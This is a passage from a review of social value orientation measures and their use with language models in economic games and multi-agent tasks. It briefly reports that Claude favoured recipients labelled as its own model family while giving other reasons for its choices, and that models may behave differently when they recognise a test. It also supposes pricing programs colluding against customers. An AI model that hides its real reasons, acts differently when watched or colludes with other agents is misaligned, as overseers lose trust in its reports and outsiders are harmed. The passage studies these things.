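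Mistaken beliefs about the partner are unlikely to explain this gap, because the partner followed a scripted rule that the prompt disclosed. The gap may arise because models treat an allocation question as one about fairness and a game as a problem with a winning answer. The tests also covered inequality and the environment, so the result applies to the whole set of tests, not to the Slider Measure alone.

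*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* found a similar gap for Qwen, which gave more than people did in a dictator game but contributed less than people did in a public goods game.

A model's role can also change its behaviour. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model shared a pool of money that could regrow over 12 rounds. When all four had equal roles, GPT-5 groups kept the pool going to the end in all five runs. When one player was a king who moved last and could take everything that remained, the pool collapsed in all five runs, after an average of 3.8 rounds. An SVO score measured beforehand would have been the same in both cases.

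### Prompting models with human profiles

Saponara and colleagues induced orientations using the Slider answers of people who had played the centipede games. These answers included 56 different sets of six choices. Each prompt listed one set, with its Slider score and category, and told the model either to act accordingly or to predict what a person with those preferences would do. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would take the money on each turn, then averaged the results, giving more weight to profiles more common among the human players.

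Without profiles, most models played too predictably. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B were almost certain to take the money on most turns, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split game. Most models also played much the same way in both games, although people had played very differently depending on the ending.

The table shows the average difference between the models' and people's probabilities of taking the money. The last column averages the percentage reductions for individual models and prompts.

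| How the game ends | Error without profiles | Error with profiles | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either player | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

The profiles helped in both games, but many models still matched human behaviour poorly. In the game that ended with nothing, only two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini, came closer to human behaviour than a player who tossed a coin on every turn. In the equal-split game, five of the eight models did.

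The coin's success suggests that some of the improvement could come from varying the prompt. Averaging over 56 different prompts makes a predictable model less predictable, which could bring it closer to people even if the profiles' content had no effect. Testing 56 prompts with irrelevant personal details would show how much of the improvement comes from variety alone.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the profiles' content matters. The next table shows the probability that a model with an individualist's profile (7.82°) or a prosocial's (37.09°) takes the money, based on the curves that Saponara's team fitted to all eight models together.

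| Turn | Ends with nothing: individualist | Ends with nothing: prosocial | Equal split: individualist | Equal split: prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

On every turn but one, models with a prosocial profile were less likely to take the money. The exception was the last turn of the game in which a final pass would leave both players with nothing, so a prosocial player has good reason to take the money.

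The last turn is the clearest test of whether models follow their profiles, because the player no longer has to guess what the other will do. In the equal-split game, taking gives the player 180 points and the other 60, while passing gives each 140. A player who passes gives up 40 points so that the other gains 80, which is worthwhile only at a weight angle above 26.6°. Someone whose outcome weights produce a Slider score of 7.82° has a smaller angle and should always take, but models with this profile did so only 54 per cent of the time. In the game that ended with nothing, every type from altruist to competitor should take, yet models passed 7 to 10 per cent of the time. The profiles shifted the models' choices in the right direction, but much less sharply than fixed preferences would.

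A close match with human behaviour doesn't show that a model understands the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the equal-split game, but it had less than a 23 per cent chance of passing the comprehension test that the human players took. It almost always got one question about the payoffs wrong. The prompts also included category names, so the study can't show whether models used the six choices or just responded to a word such as "prosocial".

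Abels and colleagues also found that instructions affect play. The estimated share of weight on the partner's payoff averaged 0.05 in the games when they told models to care only about their own payoff, and 0.93 when they told models to care only about their partner's. Kinds of model that ignored their partner's payoff by default could give it nearly all the weight when told to.

### Port of Mars and other simulations

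At least two studies from 2025 had already used SVO to condition language models in strategic interactions when Saponara's team wrote that researchers had not yet done so. Neither study compared its models with people whose SVO it had measured.

The first, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to control five players in Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on Mars. Each round, the settlement's health falls by 25, and each player gets 10 coins to spend on restoring it or on collecting resources that earn points. If health reaches zero, nobody wins, so the players need to spend an average of about 5 coins each per round on health. They can also use "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the settlement.

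The researchers gave the five players SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The table compares the two extremes.

| | −15° | 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Coins spent on health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Average final points | 10 | 4 |
| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |

Players with low angles also rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. The settlement survived in 81 per cent of games, largely because players with high angles made up for the others. When players with high angles spent less, the settlement tended to collapse.

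The prompt described the angle as how much players value their own outcomes relative to others', which is a weight angle, but classified players using the category boundaries for Slider Measure scores. This made the −15° player competitive and the 60° player altruistic. A weight angle of −15° corresponds to a Slider score of −7.82°, which is individualist, and a weight angle of 60° corresponds to 52.91°, which is prosocial. The players may have responded more to the category names than to the numbers.

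Survival fell from 81 to 71 per cent when the researchers removed the discussion at the start of each round. This is weak evidence that the players influenced one another, because the model wrote each discussion in a single response, with every player's orientation in the prompt.

The study did have human data on players with four cultural outlooks, such as valuing individual achievement or community welfare. Model players with these outlooks ranked in the same order as people in their use of dirty cards. But the model groups' average spending on health ranged from 13 to 34 coins, while the human groups' spending didn't differ significantly. Players defined by a prompt may therefore exaggerate the differences between real people with these outlooks.

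The second study, *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to control three traders. In each of ten rounds, they negotiated exchanges and then decided separately what to hand over. Traders with a proself prompt delivered less than they had promised more often than traders with a prosocial prompt. They ended with resources worth 300 on average, compared with 343 for prosocial traders. If these averages cover three traders in each of five runs, the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in broken promises also partly follows from the instructions, since the prosocial prompt told traders to pursue mutual benefit.

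### Models that reason before choosing

Saponara's team turned off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models produce before they answer, so their results may not apply when it is on. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in several one-shot games, with 100 trials of each game. The table shows the average share given away in a dictator game and how often models cooperated in two social dilemmas.

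| Model | Share given | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

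The reasoning version gave and cooperated less in every pair, though Claude's cooperation dropped only slightly. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

The table also shows that allocation choices can be a poor predictor of cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half of its money in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Claude with reasoning gave away only a third but cooperated in 96 per cent.

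In another experiment, Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent with no steps to 33 per cent with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step included ensuring self-interest. Reasoning may therefore have led the model to treat its own payoff as the goal of the task, without changing any lasting preference.

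After ten rounds of a public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less. GPT-4o players also cooperated less and less after playing with o1, so a model's cooperation rate depends partly on the other players in its group.

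### How models treat other models

Points in a game may mean little to a model. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, used more realistic tasks in which helping could interfere with the model's own work. They studied whether models act as if they care about other models' welfare for its own sake, which they call welfare regard. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings.

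In one setting, a model had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when another model arrived and could not start its own jobs. The researchers measured whether the first model gave up places in the queue. In other settings, they measured whether a model comforted an assistant that had received hostile comments, or added protections to an experiment on another model.

Claude showed apparent regard for others' welfare in 38 per cent of cases and the other models in 27 to 32 per cent. However, the ranking depended on the setting, which a single score for concern about others would hide. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue but almost never comforted another model, while Claude offered comfort more readily than material help.

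Claude and Gemini also showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok showed less for other Grok models. To find out why, Cassel and colleagues varied the recipient and its label separately in a task about sharing resources. Claude shared in 51 per cent of cases when the recipient was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but in only 15 per cent when it was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5, so it was responding to the label rather than the recipient's actual behaviour. Claude's explanations rarely mentioned the label. It usually said that sharing was efficient, or that it refused because it needed to focus on its task, so asking a model for its reasons would not have revealed the bias.

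In another task, Claude could intervene in a hostile conversation between two models, but according to the prompt, doing so would leave a certain number of other conversations unreviewed. That number affected Claude's choices in three of the six conversations tested. In those three, Claude always intervened when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose to 200.

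Outcome weights predict the response to cost, since a person with a fixed weight will help only up to a certain loss to themselves. The response to labels would require a different weight for each kind of recipient, but the Slider Measure is designed to measure only one, the weight given to an anonymous stranger. A model might treat that stranger as a person, a copy of itself or a rival company's model. Researchers should specify who the other participant is and check whether changing this affects the score.

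Even consistent helping wouldn't prove that a model cares about others' welfare. Cassel's team points out that the helping could come from general training to be helpful, an assumption that the models share a goal, or a habit of following human norms.

### Checks before using a score

Researchers should give each Slider item in both orders. They can average the two scores if the scores are close, but should report both if they fall in different categories, because the average would then describe neither set of answers.

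Asking a model to predict people's choices suits a study that uses the model to simulate people, and the researcher should compare the predictions with human data. Asking the model to make the choice itself is more relevant if it will act on someone's behalf.

The meaning of the payoffs is harder to establish. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* argues that language models have no natural equivalent of reward, so a promise of money can't motivate them as it might a person. Researchers can at least test whether a model understands the payoffs by asking who gets what under a given option, or by adding an item with one option that is better for both people. Passing these tests shows that the model can read the payoffs, but not that they motivate it. Tasks like the shared computing queue are more informative because giving something up makes it harder for the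 model to finish its work.

A model may also recognise the test. The Slider Measure's items have been public since 2011, and models may have learned them along with what each answer is supposed to mean. The Port of Mars researchers chose a little-known game partly to avoid this problem. A simple check for the Slider Measure is to add 30 to every payoff and subtract 80 instead of 50 in the scoring formula. A model with fixed outcome weights or inequality aversion would make the same choices, so its score should stay the same. If the score changes, the model may be responding to familiar numbers. Looking for comments about being tested is not enough. Cassel's team found such comments in less than 1 per cent of their transcripts, but still expected that awareness of being tested might have affected the results.

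The most important check is whether the score predicts what the model does in the task it will be used for. A researcher who induces an orientation should compare the results with the model's default play, a coin toss and a prompt with only the category name. A similar game may predict a model's own behaviour better than a preference test does. Abels and colleagues found that the preferences and decision habits they estimated from one social dilemma helped predict the same model's choices in two others.

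## What cooperation requires beyond preferences over outcomes

A weight angle describes how much a person cares about someone else's payoff, but cooperation also depends on other motives. People respond differently to the same payoffs when they think someone meant to treat them badly, when the options or their names change, or when the other person belongs to another group. Cooperation also requires abilities, such as communicating and keeping promises. Researchers can add most of the missing motives to a utility function, but each addition requires more measurement and makes the model harder to prove wrong.

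### Why someone made an offer

In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide 10 points, which are worth money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Keeping 8 points and offering 2 looks greedy if the proposer could have offered 5, but less so if the only alternative was to offer nothing. A responder who cares only about outcomes should ignore this difference, because either way the choice is between this division and nothing for either person. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

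In *Testing theories of fairness* (2008), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher removed the first player's intentions altogether in one condition of a two-player game. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 from B. B can then reward A with up to 18 points or punish A, who loses 3 points for each point B gives up. A chose the first move in one condition, while in the other the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine it, with probabilities that matched people's choices in an earlier experiment.

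B's rewards and punishments were much weaker when dice determined A's move. About 30 per cent of the Bs did not respond to the dice at all, as a selfish player would not, but nobody behaved completely selfishly when A chose the move. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because B had to state a response to every possible move in advance, and an unlucky roll might make people angrier when they experience it.

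When A chose the move, 40 per cent of Bs both rewarded generous moves and punished hostile ones. No fixed weight angle allows both. Rewarding A transfers points one for one, which requires an angle above 45°, while giving up 1 point to reduce A's payoff by 3 requires an angle below −18.4°. Inequality aversion allows both, since each response brings the payoffs closer together, but it predicts the same responses when dice chose the move. On average, Bs did respond to the dice, though weakly, so outcomes still mattered. Models that combined intentions with outcomes fitted the data best.

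Matthew Rabin proposed a way to put intentions into a utility function in 1993. A simplified version is:

utility = own payoff + ψ × kindness received × kindness returned

A move is kind if it gives the other player more than the midpoint between the most and the least they could have received, and unkind if it gives them less. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator can give them 3 or 0, so the midpoint is 1.5. Cooperating gives them 1.5 more than the midpoint, and defecting gives them 1.5 less. Rabin divides these differences by the range, which is 3, so cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. The values are the same when the other player defects.

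Facing a cooperator, a player values cooperating at 3 + ψ/4 and defecting at 5 − ψ/4, so they cooperate if ψ is above 4. Facing a defector, they value defecting at 1 + ψ/4 and cooperating at −ψ/4, so they always defect. A player with ψ above 4 therefore cooperates conditionally, which fixed outcome weights cannot produce in this game. Kindness is a proportion, so multiplying every payoff by ten raises the threshold for ψ from 4 to 40. This gives the testable prediction that people care less about returning kindness when the stakes are high.

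To judge whether a move was kind, researchers need to know what each player believes. A move that hurts someone may be well meant if the person who made it expected a different response. How kind a player considers a move therefore depends on what they think the other player expected, which is much harder to measure than a choice between two amounts of money.

### Orientation towards a known partner

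Researchers can also keep SVO but let it vary with the partner. Ackermann and colleagues gave 148 people the Slider Measure five times, first for an unknown person and then for four others. Participants could see whether each of these four had earlier chosen the competitive, individualistic, prosocial or altruistic payoff pair. The four had not known that anyone would see their choices, so they could not have been generous just to earn a favour.

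| What the other person had chosen | Average Slider score |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° |
| Competitive option | 12.4° |
| Individualistic option | 17.7° |
| Prosocial option | 28.7° |
| Altruistic option | 28.5° |

The average score was just inside the individualist range when the partner was unknown and well inside the prosocial range when the partner was prosocial. Only about 10 per cent of people never changed their score. Those who started with high scores mostly lowered them for selfish partners, and those who started with low scores mostly raised them for generous ones. Measurement error would produce some of this pattern, because an unusually high first score tends to be followed by a lower one.

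A 1998 model by David Levine turns this idea into a formula, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) describe in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*:

weight on partner's payoff = (own altruism + λ × partner's altruism) / (1 + λ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person responds to the partner's altruism. When λ is 1, the weight a person gives the partner's outcome is the average of their two levels of altruism. Someone with an altruism of 0.4 then gives a weight of 0.6 to a partner with 0.8, but only 0.1 to a partner with −0.2. The model also fits the dice experiment, because a roll of the dice is not evidence of A's altruism.

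Levine's model adds only one number, which limits what it can explain. Punishing A in the dice experiment requires a weight below −1/3. Even with λ at 1, a person with an altruism of 0.4 would punish only if they thought A's altruism was below about −1.07. Someone with that altruism would be willing to lose more than a point to take one point from B, which is an extreme thing to believe about a person who took a few points for themselves.

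### What people think they ought to do

The options available can change behaviour even when nobody else has acted. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, paired students, gave each of them $5, and gave one student in each pair, the dictator, another $5. Some dictators could only give money to the other student, while others could also take some. In another group, both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

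| Dictator's options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5 of earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators care only about outcomes, one who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing shouldn't switch to giving nothing when taking $1 becomes possible, because they can still give the $2. Yet the share who gave fell by 36 percentage points, while only about 20 per cent of dictators took the dollar. Even if everyone who took it would otherwise have given something, about another 16 per cent must have switched from giving to doing nothing.

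The groups were small, but *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test online with 430 Danish adults as dictators. The share who gave fell from 74 to 34 per cent when they could also take. The take option might have made dictators feel entitled to all the money, so the researchers had some pairs earn equal amounts first, which made clear who was entitled to what. The share who gave still fell, from 71 to 36 per cent.

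Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar effect and concluded that generosity in these games may be a product of the experiment. A person who receives money and can only keep it or share it may guess that the researcher expects them to share. List suggests that the options determine which social norm applies. When taking is possible, a person can give nothing without looking completely selfish.

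This matters for SVO because decomposed games are dictator games. The Slider Measure may be less vulnerable because it has no starting allocation, so none of its options counts as taking. But people may still treat an equal split as the answer the researcher wants.

Some people will pay to avoid deciding how to split money with someone else. Capraro and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which some dictators gave up $1 to leave the game. If they had stayed and kept everything, they would have been $1 richer and the other person no worse off. Their decision to leave may reflect a wish to avoid acting selfishly, since concern for the other person's outcome can't explain it.

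### How wording changes choices

Capraro and colleagues argue that researchers need to consider how an action is described as well as what it pays. They review several experiments in which only the words changed:

- People cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma when researchers called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game".
- Responders turned down more ultimatum offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".
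- When people chose between equal payoffs and a higher total, more of them chose the higher total if its label was "more generous", and more chose equality if its label was "more fair".

The last result is especially relevant to SVO because the Slider Measure's optional items involve the same trade-off. Someone who looks inequality-averse under one set of instructions might look like a joint gain maximiser under another.

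Not every change of wording affects behavior. Some studies found that dictators were more generous when the instructions described the money as initially belonging to the other person, but several others did not. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that researchers have repeatedly replicated the effects of language in other settings. In one experiment, recipients could choose which instructions the dictator would read, and many chose a version likely to earn them more money, evidently because they expected the wording to matter.

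Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's 2013 model accounts for such results by adding a norm to the utility function:

utility = value of own payoff + γ × how appropriate the action is

The table applies this to a dictator with an extra $5 and a γ of 2. The ratings are invented, but they follow Krupka and Weber's finding that people rate giving nothing as much less appropriate when taking is impossible.

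| Action | Money kept | Rating without take option | Utility | Rating with take option | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2 | $3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Give nothing | $5 | −0.8 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Take $1 | $6 | | | −1 | 4.0 |

The dictator gives $2 when taking is impossible and nothing when it is possible, although γ and the value of money stay the same.

A norm term could explain almost any result if researchers chose the ratings after seeing what people did. Krupka and Weber reduced this problem by asking people to rate how appropriate each action was and paying them for matching the most common answer. But these ratings measure what people think others approve of, which may differ from what they think is right. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who pays $10 for a vegan meal instead of $5 for a steak, even though most people would find the steak acceptable.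 A later model by Capraro and Perc therefore uses each person's own view of what is right, which requires collecting separate ratings from everyone.

### Whose outcomes count

Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer in which people's orientations differed greatly depending on whether the other person was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. They also cite an ultimatum game in which Palestinians rejected more offers from Israelis than from other Palestinians.

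Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, argue that group boundaries explain how people can be both cooperative and hostile. Two individuals can easily return each other's cooperation, feel empathy and come to feel safe together. Members of different groups often start with an intuitive mistrust, so they favour their own side. Evidence of this favouritism then gives each side more reason to distrust the other. If the groups also feel threatened, distrust can turn into open conflict.

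This is a theory based on a review of earlier studies, and some of the evidence is hard to compare because researchers use different games for pairs and for larger groups. Van Lange and Bergmann call a prosocial orientation a powerful predictor of cooperation, but "powerful" is too strong a term for a correlation of about 0.23 in games played for real money.

Prosocial people may direct their concern mainly towards their own group. In *Social Value Orientation Moderates Ingroup Love but Not Outgroup Hate in Competitive Intergroup Conflict* (2010), Carsten De Dreu studied people who could keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it to help their own group and harm a rival one. Prosocials spent more than proselfs on helping their group, but orientation made no difference to how much people spent on harming the rival.

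Generosity towards one's own side can still do harm when the only way to help them hurts outsiders. Suppose there are two teams of three, and a person can spend $1 to give each of their two teammates $1, but doing so costs each of the three people on the other team $1. Someone who values a teammate's dollar at 30 cents and ignores outsiders keeps the money, because the benefit to teammates is worth only 60 cents to them. Someone who values it at 60 cents spends the dollar, because the benefit is worth $1.20 to them, so the person who cares more about teammates does more harm. Valuing each outsider's dollar at just 7 cents would stop them.

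If people weigh a recipient's outcome differently depending on the recipient's group, researchers can estimate a separate weight for each group. The arithmetic stays simple, but they have to decide which groups matter and repeat the measure for each one. The same applies to language models, because some share more with a recipient labeled as a member of their own model family.

### Abilities that no angle measures

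People who want to cooperate can still fail because they don't know how. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI systems that help people and machines cooperate, lists four kinds of ability that cooperation draws on: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means predicting what others will do and knowing what they want and believe. Without it, a driver who wants to help may brake to let someone in ahead when that person was planning to pull in behind. Poor understanding can also look like a preference, as when a language model playing an altruist confused its own payoff with the other person's. Researchers can check for such confusion by asking participants which choice would earn them the most. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 people who answered this correctly before deciding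 how much to give in a dictator game. They still gave away an average of 30.8 per cent, so confusion can't explain most of their generosity.

Communication lets people share information and agree on a plan, but it helps only if they can believe each other. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, one player knew which of two options would earn the other player more, and sent that player a message that could be true or false. Many told the truth even when lying would have earned them more. When people chose between the same payoffs without sending a message, more of them chose the option that was better for themselves. Their honesty therefore came from a dislike of lying as well as from concern about the other player's money. A decomposed game measures that concern but not the dislike of lying.

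Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. Suppose two selfish people, each with a weight angle of 0°, play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but first sign a contract that fines a defector 2.5. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 2.5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns −1.5 and cooperating earns 0. Both people therefore cooperate, even though neither gives any weight to the other's outcome.

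In a 2012 experiment by Kessler and Leider, people contributed more when they could first agree on how much to contribute. Kessler and Leider think the agreement worked by raising the contribution people saw as the norm. If so, being able to make agreements can change people's motives as well as their payoffs.

Institutions are shared rules and the organisations that maintain them, such as courts, markets and traffic laws. A traffic light settles which of two drivers goes first at a junction, and it works just as well when the drivers are selfish, as long as they stop at red.

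A weight angle can't measure these abilities because a decomposed game is designed to make them unnecessary. The chooser can see both payoffs, has nobody to persuade and doesn't need to trust anyone. SVO was never meant to include these abilities, so it is unfair to criticise it for leaving them out, but we also shouldn't expect a group of highly prosocial people or AI agents to cooperate well without them. The abilities can also be dangerous without concern for others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skills such as understanding and communication can also help with deception and coercion.

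### The case for a narrow definition

Defenders of outcome preferences can point out that simple models explain a lot. Fehr and Schmidt, who developed a leading model of inequality aversion, write in a review that theories of fairness can explain the observed behaviour "in a rigorous and tractable manner". In a series of dictator games, Charness and Rabin found that pure self-interest was consistent with 68 per cent of choices, inequality aversion with 75 per cent, and a positive weight on both people's payoffs with 97 per cent. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that allows a wide range of positive weights rules out very few choices.

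Defenders of SVO can also add terms for the motives it leaves out. The table shows what each term explains and what researchers would have to measure to use it.

| Addition | What it can explain | What researchers must also measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal splits, and matching a partner's move | Choices between equality and a higher total |
| Reciprocity | Different responses to the same offer | What people think their partner could have done and meant to do |
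| Norms | The effects of wording and of a take option | How acceptable people find each action in each setting |
| Group membership | Favouring one's own group | A separate weight for each group |

An equality term is the easiest to add because it needs only one more number, which researchers can estimate from the same kind of choices as the weight angle and then use in a new game. A reciprocity term is harder to apply to a new game because people's beliefs may differ there. A norm term needs new ratings whenever the options or the wording change, so researchers can't use a model fitted to one dictator game to predict choices in another until they collect those ratings. A model with all four additions could fit most of the experiments above, but six Slider choices are far too few to estimate it.

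Separate measures of prosociality may be better than one large model. Capraro and colleagues describe a study by Chapman and colleagues (2018) in which eight standard measures of prosociality fell into three groups: altruism, punishment and inequality aversion. The three were almost unrelated, so a person's generosity poorly predicted whether they would punish someone. No single score could summarise all three, which is a reason not to treat SVO as a general measure of how cooperative someone is. But the finding supports measuring concern for others' outcomes separately, because a combined score would hide which of the three affected a result.

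A narrow definition also lets researchers find out why people cooperate. If they defined prosociality as cooperating, they would count individualists who cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner as prosocial, and could not predict how differently those individualists treat a partner who always cooperates.

The take-option experiments are a bigger problem for this defence than the experiments on intentions. Intentions matter when someone else has acted, and decomposed games are designed to exclude that. But norms can affect choices in the decomposed game itself, so an SVO score may partly measure how strongly a person follows the norm that the task brings to mind. Researchers could test this by presenting the same payoffs with different wording. If everyone's score moved by the same amount, the measure would still rank people correctly, although the weights would be wrong. If some people's scores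 moved much more than others', the ranking would also depend on the wording.

### When concern for a partner harms others

Dafoe and colleagues warn that more cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group, for example through collusion. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Their payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma, with a high price as the cooperative move, but their customers now have a payoff too.

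| Prices | First seller | Second seller | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| First high, second low | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Both low | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Two selfish sellers both charge the low price, which is best for customers and gives the highest total payoff across sellers and customers. If each has a weight angle above 33.7° towards the other, both charge the high price. Each seller then gains 2, and their customers lose 8. Researchers who measured only the sellers' payoffs would count this as successful cooperation between prosocial people. A designer who set two pricing programs to 45° towards each other would also give them a reason to collude.

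Concern for customers can solve the problem, but more concern for the other seller can't. Suppose each seller values the other's payoff as much as their own. If they also value a point for customers at more than a quarter of a point for themselves, each will undercut a rival who charges the high price, so they can't both keep prices high. Both are certain to charge the low price only if they value a point for customers at more than three-quarters of a point for themselves.
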